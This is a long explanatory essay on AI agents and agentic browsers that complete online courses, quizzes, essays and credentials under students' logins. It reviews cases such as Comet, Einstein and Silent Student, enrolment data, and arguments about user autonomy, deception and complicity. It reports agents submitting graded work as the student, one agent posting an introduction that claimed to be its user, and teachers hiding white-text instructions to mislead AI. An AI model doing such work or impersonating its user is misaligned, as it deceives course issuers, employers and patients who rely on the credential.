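# AI agents that complete courses, exams and credentials for their users

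## How AI agents complete online courses and tests

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Since about mid-2025, people have published demonstrations of agents entering online courses under a student's login, playing the lectures, answering the quizzes, and writing and submitting the papers. The agent usually works through an agentic browser, a web browser with built-in AI that can read pages, click, type and submit forms for the user, often inside accounts the user has already logged in to. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are two well-known examples.

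The agent works on a course platform, the software an institution uses to teach and grade a course online. Teachers often call this a learning management system. Universities use platforms such as Canvas and Blackboard, and Coursera offers courses to anyone. Agents do best in asynchronous courses, which have no live meetings and let students work in their own time. Students do everything in these courses by clicking, typing answers or uploading files, usually with nobody watching.

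At the end of the course, the student receives a credential, meaning a grade, certificate, degree or licence that other people use to infer what its holder knows or can do. The issuer is the university, test provider or licensing body that awards it. A relying party is anyone who acts on the credential without testing the holder, such as an employer reading a CV, a patient choosing a dentist or a university admitting a transfer student.

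### From instruction to submission

The user first tells the agent what to do in ordinary language. Anna Mills, who teaches English at a California community college, has followed these tools closely. In her October 2025 essay *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, she imagines a student asking the browser to log in to Canvas and complete everything due that day.

The software then runs in a loop. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent observes the page, reasons over what it has seen and done so far, and performs an action such as clicking a button, filling in a form or moving to another page. That action changes the page, so the agent observes again and chooses its next action. To complete a quiz, the agent opens the list of assignments, opens the quiz, reads the first question, generates an answer and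 selects it. It does the same for the remaining questions and then presses "submit". For an essay, it reads the assignment and the grading criteria, generates the text and places it in the submission box. Then it returns to the list and looks for whatever is still due.

The student gives the agent access to the course platform. In an agentic browser, the student has usually logged in already, and the agent acts in that session. With other products, the student provides a username and password. Either way, the platform records the work under the student's name.

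The agent also keeps what Wang and colleagues call an interaction history, a running record of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses. This lets the agent use text from a reading on one page when it reaches a quiz on another. The record is also a security problem. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and found that all of them sometimes carried private data from one website to another, even when nobody was attacking them. A student who gives an agent access to a university account therefore risks leaking private data to other websites, whether or not the student uses the agent to cheat.

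Most of what an agent does on a course platform earns no marks, but some of its actions are graded steps, which count towards the credential. These include answering a scored quiz, submitting an essay and posting in a discussion that the teacher marks. The agent uses the same loop for graded and ungraded actions. Software that can collect a student's deadlines from course pages can also take the quizzes, and anyone who wants it to collect deadlines but refuse quizzes has to add that restriction separately.

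### How this differs from older cheating

Contract cheating means having another person or a company do assessed work that the student then submits as their own. It normally involves a second person, a payment and a delivered file. Copying from a chatbot needs no second person, but the student still has to take the question to the chatbot and bring the answer back. The blogger rawveg argues in *Six Words and a Login* that both methods left a boundary where the student's work stopped and someone else's began, and that an agent removes it by operating the student's account directly.

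Impersonation inside course platforms predates AI agents. Some contract-cheating companies have long completed whole courses for students, with a hired person logging in as the student from the first week to the last. Agents make this cheaper and easier, and the student no longer has to find and pay another person who might later tell someone.

A student who pastes a question into a chatbot has at least seen it, but Mills points out that a student who uses an agent may never find out what the assignments were. This is a problem for the common advice that teachers should fight cheating by setting more interesting work, because interesting work can't deter a student who never opens it.

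Some products ask for the student's approval before submitting an essay, which gives the student a chance to read it. Others do everything from login to submission after a single instruction.

### The record since 2025

The first demonstrations came before the products that made the news. Mills mentions a video of an agent completing a course in Canvas, which the instructor Tim Mousel had posted about four months before her essay. ChatGPT Agent, included in a $20-a-month subscription, could already do such work, as could Manus, an agent then in limited release.

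In September 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, announced that students could use Comet, previously a $200 product, for free. Within weeks a developer posted a clip of Comet working through a Coursera web design assignment in response to the prompt "Complete the assignment." Roytburg (2025), in *Perplexity’s 31-year-old CEO horrified*, reports that the 16-second clip appeared to show an assignment meant to take 45 minutes, and that the developer tagged the company with the words "Just completed my Coursera course." Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied, "Absolutely don't do this."

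The video lasts 16 seconds and covers one assignment, not a whole course. Mills ran her own, more informative test that autumn. She opened a free Canvas account with no real student data, ran Comet in its student mode, and watched it go straight into completing quizzes. The same month, a task force of the Modern Language Association, the main American scholarly body for languages and literature, warned that agentic browsers could complete assignments with no involvement from the student.

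Einstein followed in February 2026. Advait Paliwal, a 22-year-old who had left a master's programme in computer science at Brown University, made it, according to the Inside Higher Ed article quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Comet was a general browser that was also good at coursework, whereas Paliwal designed and advertised Einstein only for Canvas. According to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, the website advertised that Einstein could attend lectures, write papers, take tests and join discussions, all inside the student's account.

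Einstein lasted about a week. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, collected the reactions. Michelle Kassorla, a teacher who tried the product, concluded that it was a wrapper around OpenClaw, an existing agent, and that she had given that agent free access to her son's computer. Marc Watkins, who studies AI and education at the University of Mississippi, couldn't tell whether Einstein was a hoax, a failed launch or a piece of performance. Paliwal took it down after receiving several cease-and-desist letters, including one from the company that owns Canvas, and said that he had meant to alert educators. If Kassorla was right, the agent that did the work, OpenClaw, remained available after Einstein was gone.

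Before Einstein disappeared, a reporter used it to take a free, self-paced introduction to statistics for The Atlantic's *Is Schoolwork Optional Now?* (2026). The course website recommended the class to undergraduates, medical students and even lecturers. Einstein finished all eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour and ended with a perfect score, though one quiz took it 15 attempts. The reporter, by their own account, hardly read the course website.

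Developers, teachers and journalists ran these trials, but students were also using agents to complete courses for credit, Dana Goldstein and Alan Blinder reported in the New York Times on 10 August 2026. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), some American students now hand an entire online course to an agent and spend the time on their phones or on video games. The agent logs in to Canvas or Blackboard, takes the quizzes, watches the videos, writes the papers and joins class discussions as the student. Karen Costa, who has taught online for 20 years, recalled asking whether she was only interacting with a robot. A community college teacher quoted in This Week in Startups' *AI Agents Cheating on College Tests* (2026) said that experienced teachers can usually recognise low-effort AI work within 30 seconds. The podcast and the Chinese summary both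 describe the problem as one of online courses, and the podcast's hosts narrow it to asynchronous ones.

The Times also found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly would write a whole paper for a student on request. Two kinds of AI company document are relevant to this finding. A usage policy is a company's rules on what people may do with its products. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is a company's public statement of how its models should act.

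By November 2026, the Wyoming start-up Eldorado Ignition offered a subscription service called Silent Student. It had begun recruiting student members about two months earlier under the slogan "Your nights, back". According to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026), the student logs in to a school account through the app and picks a course, and the software finds the assignments and enters the answers. It connects to Canvas and Google Classroom, and on Canvas it also writes essays, which the student has to approve before submission. Prices run from $11.99 a month for one or two subjects to $49.99 for unlimited use.

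In the company's demonstration video, the software completes and submits a mock assignment in 3 minutes and 33 seconds and scores 8 out of 8. It reads a graph in a chemistry problem and works out the current through a resistor in a circuit diagram. The video is an advertisement, so it is weak evidence of how well the software performs, but reading graphs and circuit diagrams is more advanced than choosing among written answers. The company says responsibility lies with the students. On 17 November it also revised its terms to let it close any professor's or teaching assistant's account without notice.

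### Whether an agent can finish a whole course

Within days of Einstein's launch, *Secret Agent Man*, a piece in the education technology newsletter Second Breakfast, called the product a scam and denied that agents could do what Paliwal advertised, at least not consistently. It argued that courses vary too much, since no two professors, even in the same department, teach, grade or set up a course platform in the same way. It also gave little weight to demonstrations, arguing that even twenty videos of an agent answering quiz questions would not show that agents can complete a degree.

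An agent reads each page and decides what to do there, so an unfamiliar layout only adds some steps. Variety would be a more serious obstacle to a script, which follows a fixed list of clicks and breaks when a button moves. Teachers who know the tools seem less reassured by variety than the newsletter's author was. Mills's own asynchronous course in reading and writing includes staged drafts, free choice of topic, links to personal experience and shared annotation of texts, and she predicts that an agent could complete much of it. In the undated slides *Agentic AI*, a physics teacher reports a trial. He had an agent take the second exam in his third-semester modern physics course, using the platform's "test student" account, and wrote, "Aced it." The agent then read the guidelines for the course's research paper and submitted one with five real journal references.

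There now seems to be little doubt that the written work is good enough. An MIT committee concluded in August 2026 that AI can complete almost all the written assignments the university's undergraduates receive (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*).

The complaint about demonstrations has held up better, because people post the runs that work. The Atlantic's trial is the best public evidence, because an outsider chose the course and reported the failures, but it is one run of one free course with quizzes that evidently allowed retries. None of the works above gives a completion rate over a sample of real courses, with several runs of each and a count of how often a person had to step in. That experiment would be fairly cheap to run and more informative than further videos.

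An agent that is too erratic for, say, a bank's accounts department could still be adequate for a course that averages its marks and lets students try again. Suppose a course has 40 graded steps of equal weight, and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the course without a mistake is only 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, but its expected mark is 95%. If the course allows retries, an agent that gets full marks on a quiz only one time in five has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%, of getting them at least once in 15 attempts. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real errors are not independent, since an agent that misreads a question may well misread it again.

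The February doubt is now much weaker for quizzes, papers and discussion posts in asynchronous courses. Agents can do these, though it is unclear how often a student has to help. The doubt still applies to courses with a supervised assessment, which is an exam, interview or task during which someone checks who is doing the work and with what help. Supervision can take place in person, as in an exam hall, or through remote proctoring, which uses a webcam, screen recording or software that locks the computer. None of the episodes above involved either kind of supervision.

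### How many students do it

Much less is known about how often students hand whole courses to AI agents. The Times report shows that some do and that teachers in several places think they are seeing it, but it is a collection of accounts and gives no rate. Teachers can't easily estimate the rate either, because an essay submitted by an agent may be identical to one a student pasted in from a chatbot.

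The available numbers concern AI cheating in general. Kumar (2026), in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, cites the largest study, published in *Science* this year, which put the rate at 9%. Its data come from spring 2024, when chatbots wrote noticeably worse essays and agentic browsers were not yet on the market. Kumar, a philosopher, then asked the students in his own introductory course, and 68% admitted using language models against a course's rules. The two figures are not comparable, because one class is a small, unrepresentative sample and a student who broke the rules once in two years counts the same as one who breaks them every week. Kumar suspects his figure is too low, since students may not have believed the survey was anonymous.

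In spring 2026, the average score on Roberto Serrano's midterm in advanced mathematical economics at Brown was 96, and nearly half the class had a perfect score. Past averages had ranged from the 60s to the 80s, Svrluga (2026) reported in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*. The hosts of This Week in Startups compared each student's marks on the take-home midterm and the in-person final for what seems to be the same class. One student scored 95.5 and then 95, and another scored 59 and then 55, but most of the others had a wide gap between the two exams. A few students had zeros on the final because they had dropped the class, so their gaps aren't evidence of AI use. Overall, the scores are good evidence that many students in an able class used AI when nobody was watching. They don't show that any student used an agent, which would hardly have been necessary for a single take-home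 exam.

Some evidence suggests that only a minority of students were using agents in mid-2026. In *Student AI use*, Reagle describes requiring his students to document their use of AI and link to their draft histories. He saw them use AI for each separate stage of an essay, from the thesis to the finished prose, but he wrote about directing an agent to do the whole sequence as something still to come. One professor's classes are limited evidence too. Some students probably do use agents for whole courses, and the practice is probably growing, but nobody seems to have measured it.

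It is much easier to count the students who could have an agent complete an online course than those who do. American degree-granting institutions had 19.6 million students in autumn 2024, according to Phil Hill's analysis of federal enrolment figures in On EdTech's *Fall 2024 IPEDS Data Profile of US Higher Ed Online Education*. Of these, 26.5%, or about 5.2 million, studied wholly online, and 54.8% took at least one online course. Among graduate students, 40.5% studied wholly online.

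An autumn count misses students who start in January or take a short summer course, many of whom are working adults. Hill therefore prefers a count over the full year. On EdTech's *2024-25 IPEDS 12-Month Data* reports that 31% of students took only online courses in 2024–25, about 8 million people, of whom 6.2 million were undergraduates. Another 35% took a mix of online and in-person courses. The pandemic pushed these shares up, and they have not gone back down. In On EdTech's *Online Enrollments Have Found a New Equilibrium*, Hill finds that the share of students taking at least one online course moved by no more than 0.4 percentage points over three years.

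All of these figures overstate the exposure somewhat. The Postsecondary National Policy Institute's *Distance Learners in Higher Education* (2026) quotes the federal definition of distance education, which covers teaching done "synchronously or asynchronously", so a weekly video seminar counts as online. Some asynchronous courses also end in a supervised exam. The number of students whose entire grade in at least one course depends on unsupervised work is therefore smaller than Hill's totals, though surely still in the millions. Most of these students are not looking for an easy option. Mills notes that 57% of course offerings at California's community colleges were fully online in 2023, and that many students who take them have jobs, families or disabilities that rule out regular trips to campus.

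### The credentials within reach

The episodes so far concern courses, but people use the word "credential" for things that an agent can reach to very different degrees.

University course grades are the central case. A single grade rarely matters much to an employer or anyone else who relies on a degree, because the degree is made up of dozens of grades. If an agent completed one course in an on-campus degree, the degree would still mostly reflect the student's own work. In a wholly online degree with no supervised exams, nothing in the structure limits how many courses an agent could complete.

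Online certificates are more vulnerable to agents. Vanderbilt University offers a beginners' course on AI agents through Coursera that takes about six hours and has five assignments, all graded by AI. Those who finish get a certificate they can add to their LinkedIn profile. An agent could complete the course and a second AI could grade it without anyone reading the material or the answers. Employers may already discount such certificates because they represent a few hours of effort at most.

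Workplace training looks similar on the screen, with a self-paced module, a few questions and a record of completion. Hardman's *The Great Online Learning Reset?* (2025) described how people who run corporate training were sharing videos of Manus and other agents finishing such courses in minutes. The employer usually issues the record and is also the first to rely on it. Much of this training, on subjects such as fire safety or the handling of personal data, exists because a law or an insurer requires it. Staff who have clicked through it for years without paying much attention were not learning much either.

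A language test is short, candidates take it in one sitting, and universities and immigration authorities act on the result without further checks. The established tests therefore verify candidates' identity and supervise them, in a test centre or by remote proctoring. An agent that works by reading pages and clicking has no obvious way to take the test in a test centre. Whether it can take the test at home depends on how well the proctoring works.

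Professional licences are the hardest credentials for an agent to obtain for its user, and the ones that could do the most harm if false. A nurse or an engineer typically needs a degree, a supervised exam and a period of supervised practice, and an agent can help fake only the parts that the user does alone at a computer. Renewal is less strict, because many licensing bodies require continuing-education courses every few years but often accept self-paced online ones that end in a short quiz.

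## The case for leaving the choice to the user

Some people think that neither AI companies nor course platforms should stop a student from handing coursework to an agent. They say the user should decide and bear any penalty that follows. Most of the view's public defenders make or sell the tools. Their financial interest is a reason to check their factual claims, but it doesn't make their argument unsound, and several critics of the tools accept parts of it.

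### What the makers say

Advait Paliwal, who built the coursework agent Einstein, has given the most ambitious defence. He told 404 Media that horses became freer once cars took over their work, and that people have learned to value themselves too much by what they produce. As a teaching assistant he had tried to change his university from the inside, but politics got in the way, and he concluded that institutions would evolve only if forced. Academica's *Agentic AI tool sparks debate on the creation of higher ed models* reports that he says he values learning and objects to "credentialism", or education that has become mostly about the certificate. He told The Atlantic "You can blame me", and that more people needed to know what was coming.

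These statements don't fit together very well, since one implies that students should use Einstein to escape worthless labour and the other warns teachers that its use is a danger. Marc Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, suspects that neither account is true and that Paliwal wanted to make money quickly, though Watkins admits he may be wrong. His main evidence is that the website's claims were toned down under criticism. Times Higher Education's *Strange case of 'Einstein AI' spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026) found that a promise to "knock out assignments" while students slept had become a promise to prepare flashcards and study plans overnight.

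Eldorado Ignition, the company behind the homework service Silent Student, made its case in an email to the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, quoted by The Korea Daily. It argued that students memorise information for tests and immediately forget it, that most repetitive assignments take hours and teach little, and that many students were already using AI for them. It added that "the final responsibility lies with the students".

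### The student's own risk

Most university students are adults, and nobody else checks how hard they work or whether they read the book. A student who has an agent complete a course gives up the learning and risks a penalty, and adults are normally free to do both. Perplexity came close to this argument when responding to complaints about its Comet browser. Its spokesperson Beejoli Shah said in The Verge's *Tech companies don't care that students use their AI agents to cheat* that "cheaters in school ultimately only cheat themselves". Ralph Russo, who directs information technology programmes at Tulane University, says nearly the same thing in The Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI bot that submits homework for students starts an arms race*, but as a warning to students.

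A credential exists to inform other people, so cheating can harm more than the student who chooses it. The student's consent doesn't cover an employer who hires for a skill the student lacks, or classmates who did the work and hold the same grade. Hendrick's *The Death of the University Degree* recounts how Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to end the unsupervised exams that the university had allowed for 133 years, a loss honest students hadn't consented to. If cheating harmed only the cheater, the argument for leaving the choice to the user would be close to decisive for adults.

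Accepting the penalty "if caught" doesn't settle the matter either, because most of the deterrent comes from the chance of being caught. Suppose an assignment takes 20 hours and the penalty for cheating is as bad for the student as 100 hours of work. A student who cares only about the work and the penalty will cheat unless the chance of detection is above one in five. Silent Student's maker reserves the right to close professors' accounts. Companies often exclude hostile users, and this one may simply want to avoid bad publicity. But teachers are the people best placed to study the product and recognise its work, so excluding them makes customers less likely to face the responsibility the company assigns to them.

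The argument also assumes that the user is an adult. Instructure, which owns Canvas, told The Verge that its customers include 40% of American school districts, and Silent Student also works with Google Classroom, which many schools use. Even if a 15-year-old can decide how to spend an evening, adults don't usually let students that age decide whether to learn algebra.

### A general tool and other people's rules

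A browser maker sells to everyone and has some reason not to want to invigilate exams for every university. One teacher bans AI, another allows it for outlines, and a third requires it. The rule may be in a syllabus that the agent never opens. The agent also can't easily tell a student from a teacher who is trying out a course, as Anna Mills was when she had Comet take quizzes in her own Canvas account. Perplexity's spokesperson pointed out that people have used every learning tool "since the abacus" for cheating, and Instructure has said it doesn't want to "police the tools".

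Companies add that most use is honest. In Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), Jenny Maxwell, head of education at the company that makes Grammarly, estimates that cheating makes up about 10% of student AI use. This is an executive's estimate, and the share of uses that involve cheating is a poor guide to the share of students who cheat. But even if the figure were much higher, a crude restriction would disrupt a lot of legitimate use. In *An Open Letter to Perplexity AI*, Watkins, who tells universities not to buy Comet, grants that it is an open question whether technology companies should shape morals by limiting what their users can do.

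The claim that a tool can't see the rules is weaker for an agent than for a word processor, because an agent reads the page before it acts. A quiz page often shows how many points each question is worth, and an assignment page may include an instruction to work alone. Mills has suggested that AI companies could instruct their agents, through fixed code or their models' standing instructions, not to complete work while logged in to a student account on Canvas, Moodle, Blackboard or D2L. As of October 2025, she thought no company had really tried.

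Rules on AI also vary less for whole assignments than for outlines or grammar. In May 2026, Queen's University in Canada announced that it will treat having AI complete an entire assignment as ghostwriting, even in classes that permit AI. A company can conclude that very few teachers want an agent to take a student's quiz, even if it doesn't know each teacher's policy on brainstorming.

Some companies have also undermined their own claim to neutrality. In October 2025 Perplexity ran one advertisement in which a "student" described how his peers used its Comet browser for multiple-choice homework, and another in which an actor told students that Comet could take quizzes for them. Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025) contrasts this with Chegg, a homework-help company that always called its products study aids, even after its name became slang for cheating.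 Perplexity later said it had cut ties with an advertising agency that had "taken liberties".

This argument doesn't defend Einstein or Silent Student, because their makers built and advertised them to do students' coursework. David Hitchcock, a historian at Canterbury Christ Church University, called Einstein the most thorough "automated contract cheating engine" so far. The argument does defend a general assistant that explains a concept, comments on a draft or helps with an outline, because teachers disagree about whether to allow such help and the page may not state a rule.

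### Coursework that teaches little

Many teachers agree with part of the makers' complaint about coursework. Matthew Kirschenbaum, an English professor at the University of Virginia and a critic of agents, told 404 Media that universities had largely adopted a transactional model, in which students pay tuition and receive a credential years later. If education is a transaction, he said, software can carry it out for the student. *The Higher Ed Crisis Isn't New* argues that the system stopped being about learning long before generative AI arrived.

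The complaint is most believable for workplace training. Moodle's *Over half (52%) of American employees have used AI* reports a survey in which 25% of employees said their training had little impact, wasn't worth their time and didn't prepare them for their roles, and 46% sped up the videos or let them play while doing something else. Just over half had used AI on mandatory training, including 12% who had it take the entire course. Achour (2025), in *What Workplaces Miss When They Panic About AI Tools*, blames the design of the training rather than lazy staff. She also describes a Moodle survey in which 20% used AI to complete mandatory training, so the shares depend a good deal on the question. Moodle sells learning software, so it has a reason to find existing training bad, and three-quarters of the employees in its own survey didn't say their training wasn't worth their time.

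Some experimental evidence from university courses now counts against the complaint. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of access to an AI tutor built into students' courses, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Access lowered participation on the course platform by 0.90 standard deviations and final grades by 0.37, compared with other sections of the same course. If grades follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.37 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The estimated losses were larger for students whose parents had not gone to university.

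The paper suggests that the tutor displaced existing learning activities. If those activities had been worthless, dropping them should not have lowered the students' grades. However, the trial tested a tutor, not an agent that does the work. Final grades can also include marks for the skipped activities, so part of the fall may not reflect lost learning. Exam results are better evidence of whether students learned less. In an analysis by The Economist, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026), schoolchildren's homework marks rose and their exam marks fell.

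A task can be worth doing even if an agent can do it. Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, describes a course on building software around machine-learning models, which he teaches to between 100 and 170 students. Agents could do every assignment, yet he barely changed what he wanted students to learn. The old homework was good for learning but was no longer good evidence that a student had learned, so he stopped using work done at home to test understanding and moved to conversations with teaching assistants, exams and a video demonstration. Some of these changes went against what research recommends as good teaching.

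Paliwal's comparison to horses has the same problem. Passengers need a carriage to get them somewhere and don't care what pulls it, but a teacher doesn't need another essay on *Hamlet* and assigns one because of how writing it affects the student. Econlib's *AI and the Art of Judgment* compares passing off AI text as one's own to using a powered lifting suit to fake a workout.

Some tasks are pointless. A nurse who has passed the same data-protection module six times probably learns nothing from the seventh. But a student or employee who quietly hands such a task to an agent helps keep it in place. The record shows full completion and good marks, so the person who set the task has no reason to drop it unless someone complains openly. McMaster University's guidance *Agentic AI* suggests that instructors ask students what learning an activity supports and what they would lose by automating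 it. A student can ask the instructor the same questions, or ask for an exemption test. Speaking up is easier for people with a secure job or a friendly professor, and some complaints will change nothing. Those who complain without success still have a grievance against the course, but if an agent completes it for them, their record of completion is still false.

### Disabled students and help with navigation

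Agents could help people who find websites hard to use. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) studied how one technology expert with low vision used agentic browsers, and found the experience fluid and flexible despite the tools' current limits. One expert is a very small sample, but it is reasonable to expect a benefit, because a blind student can say "open this week's reading" instead of listening to a screen reader work through every menu on the page. Students with attention difficulties, or with five courses and a job, may want an agent to gather their deadlines.

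A broad block on agents would stop harmless uses as well as cheating. In November 2025 Foothill College in California proposed asking Instructure to detect and block automated activity that simulates student actions, and to keep outside agents out of student accounts. Read literally, this request covers an agent that opens the reading as well as one that takes the quiz. Cruder traps for AI can also mislead disabled students. Some teachers hide text in an assignment, in white on a white background, so that an AI system will follow it and give a wrong answer. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility* explains that screen readers don't normally announce the colour or size of text, so they read the hidden words aloud to a blind student as if they were part of the question.

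EDUCAUSE Review's *The Case for Embedded Digital Accessibility* explains that Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbids federally funded institutions to treat people differently because of a disability, and that this covers course platforms that don't work with assistive technology. A blanket ban on agents is therefore legally risky for American colleges, though the law doesn't require them to admit every agent.

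Institutions can also overreact to planning tools. According to an article quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association, a student named Chuang advertised software that would show students where they were falling short and how to get an A with the least work possible. More than 1,000 students signed up. He said the university disabled his accounts and was investigating him for making an "AI cheating tool", a description he disputes. The advertisement doesn't prove what the software did, but planning how to get an A with the least work is not in itself cheating.

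An agent can navigate a course without supplying the answers, and designers have started to separate the agent's steps from the user's decisions. *Morae* (2025) proposes an agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when the user has a choice to make. The project began with a week-long field study of four users. WebMCP, a new browser standard from Google and Microsoft, lets a website list the actions that an agent may call, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A course platform could list "show my deadlines" and "open the reading" and leave out "answer question 4". An agent could still ignore the list and click on the page, so the list would work only if AI companies made their agents respect it.

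Whether an agent's help is acceptable has to depend on who chooses the answer. A student who can't use a keyboard may dictate an answer for the agent to type and submit, and that answer is the student's own work. The course platform receives the same clicks whether the student or the agent chose the answer, but the agent has a record of whether the student supplied it. Accessibility is therefore a strong argument against platforms blocking agents, but a weak one against an assistant declining to produce answers to graded questions. The argument applies to every kind of credential, including a licence, because a disabled nurse needs to reach the course materials as much as anyone.

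### If one product refuses, another will comply

Even critics of the tools often argue that trying to stop them is futile. Network for Public Education carried an essay whose author supports a boycott of Perplexity but expects a game of "whac-a-mole", in which a new bad actor replaces each one that teachers stop. Educators Technology's *Agentic AI in Education Guide* (2026) makes a similar point about Einstein: a legal letter cannot shut down freely available technology. The decisive letter seems to have concerned the product's name rather than cheating. Paliwal told Times Higher Education that it came from the firm that licenses Albert Einstein's name for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, so the same product under another name would not have infringed that trademark.

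The companies that run course platforms also doubt that AI agents can be blocked. Anthology, which makes Blackboard, considers AI extremely difficult to block and recommends changing teaching instead. Instructure told The Verge that it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents". Both companies would have to build and pay for any block, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but independent experts share their doubt. Phillip Dawson, who has researched digital cheating at Monash University for more than a decade, wrote in November 2026 that he wasn't sure universities could block services such as Silent Student.

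Most of these statements are about platforms trying to keep agents out. An AI company that makes its own agent decline graded work has an easier job, because it doesn't have to detect anyone else's software. Determined students would go elsewhere, but many students aren't determined, and small obstacles matter to them. The Argument describes the reverse effect, in which AI has removed nearly all the effort that cheating used to take, and a behaviour that takes no effort can go from being an exception to being normal.

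Watkins made a similar point in early 2026. He expected few students to run their own agents, which were insecure and erratic, and thought the more immediate threat was the simple agent built into a browser such as Comet. If companies blocked coursework in the free, familiar products, a student would have to find another service, pay for it and trust it with a university password. Silent Student's easy-to-use app has weakened this argument somewhat, but the app still costs money, and signing up for a service that exists to do homework is more deliberate than typing an instruction into a browser that is already open.

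Pressure has also worked in a few cases. In 2022 Watkins complained to OpenAI about Moonbeam, a writing app built on its model that was advertised to students as a way to cheat, and publicly criticised the app's developer. By November the developer had dropped the student marketing. Google paused a test of a "homework help" button in Chrome after teachers objected, though it described the pause as a response to early user feedback. Neither case shows that students cheated less. A developer who loses access to one company's model can also switch to another, or run one independently.

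Nobody seems to have measured how many students would give up on cheating if the main products refused to help. As the futility argument suggests, refusals can't be expected to protect an unsupervised exam, because a few determined cheats can make its results unreliable. But even a partial reduction in cheating on ordinary coursework would be worthwhile, so the argument is a poor reason for a widely used product to do nothing about it.

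### Where the choice really is the user's

Ponder's *I went to a math class at Caltech* describes an introductory course in which the professor no longer grades the homework, because everyone was using AI. A student there who gives the problems to an agent loses some practice but deceives nobody. The same is true of a person who takes a free online course out of curiosity and never shows anyone a certificate. The autonomy argument fully applies in these cases, and refusing to help would only inconvenience the user.

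Short online certificates are a less clear case. Letting an agent earn one harms nobody until the user puts it on a CV as proof of a skill. The employer then has an interest that the user can't waive.

If only the employer relies on a workplace training course, the employer can tell staff to let an agent click through it. An employee can't make that decision alone, and the employer can't make it for training in fire safety or the handling of patients' data, because colleagues, patients and regulators depend on someone having learned the material.

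The autonomy argument fails for university grades and professional licences because too many other people rely on them. Students still have good reason to demand a better course if theirs is bad, as does a nurse to ask the licensing body to scrap a useless quiz required for licence renewal.

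## The case for an assistant that declines graded work

A student can't waive an employer's interest in an honest grade, but that alone doesn't mean software should refuse to do the student's work. A university could punish the student without restricting the tool, as it does when someone types a plagiarised essay on a word processor. People who want assistants to refuse must also argue that an assistant that does graded work and submits it takes part in misleading whoever relies on the result.

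### The argument from deception

The argument has five steps:

1. By submitting graded work, a student tells the issuer that they did it themselves, with no more help than the rules allow.
2. An agent that does the work and submits it under the student's name makes that statement to the issuer, and the statement is false.
3. The issuer has not consented to the deception, and neither have the employers, patients and other relying parties who act on the grade later.
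4. Only the people whom a deception would mislead can consent to it, so the student's request doesn't settle the matter.
5. An assistant should therefore decline the work unless the course allows an agent to do it.

Most quizzes don't ask students to sign a statement that the work is their own, but submitting one usually implies it. Similarly, readers take a name at the top of an essay to mean "I wrote this". Durham University's *Agentic browsers and Companions* warns students that institutions would regard using these tools in assessments as a deliberate attempt to deceive. But what a submission implies depends on the rules. If a teacher asks the class to have an agent take a quiz and report how it did, nobody makes a false claim and the argument doesn't apply.

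That the agent makes the statement is less obvious, because one could say that the student makes it and the agent only transmits it. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the animator, who utters or transmits words, from the author, who composes them, and the principal, who is committed by them. A secretary who types a dictated letter is only an animator. If the secretary also composed the letter, the recipient would lose nothing, because a business letter is meant to show what the manager will stand behind, and who chose the words rarely matters. But a graded essay is evidence about the student only if the principal is also the author. An agent that writes and submits the essay is both author and animator, without the reader knowing it.

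In some cases, the agent also makes an explicitly false statement. Yun Moh, a college instructional designer, gave ChatGPT's agent an icebreaker exercise for a class. Moh told The Verge that the agent posted an introduction in which it claimed to be Moh.

Philosophers usually hold that deceiving someone requires intending to cause a false belief, as James Mahon explains in *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whether AI agents have such intentions is disputed, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer. If agents don't have them, the student is the only deceiver, but the company that decides what its agent will do has supplied the means, which raises the question of whether the company is complicit.

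An agent that completes a course for a student can mislead employers even if no teacher reads the work. The Modern Language Association, quoted by Downes, has warned of a closed loop in which AI generates the assignments, an agent submits the work and AI evaluates it. The student still leaves with a certificate, and an employer who reads it will assume that the student learned something.

### Complicity

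Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally participate in it, even if their part made no difference to the outcome. This principle fits the makers of Einstein and Silent Student well, since they built products to do students' coursework. It also weakens their reply that a student would otherwise have used another service. The principle applies less to a browser company that would prefer students not to cheat, because the company doesn't intend to participate in cheating.

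Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower bar for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). On their account, someone is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to another person's wrongdoing and know, or should know, that they are contributing. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes the complicity worse but isn't necessary for it. They also think the degree of complicity depends partly on how bad the wrong is and how central the contribution was.

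A general browser does worse by this standard. One faked quiz is usually a small wrong, but the agent's role in it is central, because it does everything after the first instruction. The company knows that students use its product this way, and in each case the software has read the page with the quiz and its points. Perplexity also paid people $20 for each American student they persuaded to download its Comet browser, according to The Verge. Referral fees are ordinary, but a company that recruits students and runs advertisements about quizzes can't easily claim not to know what students do with the product.

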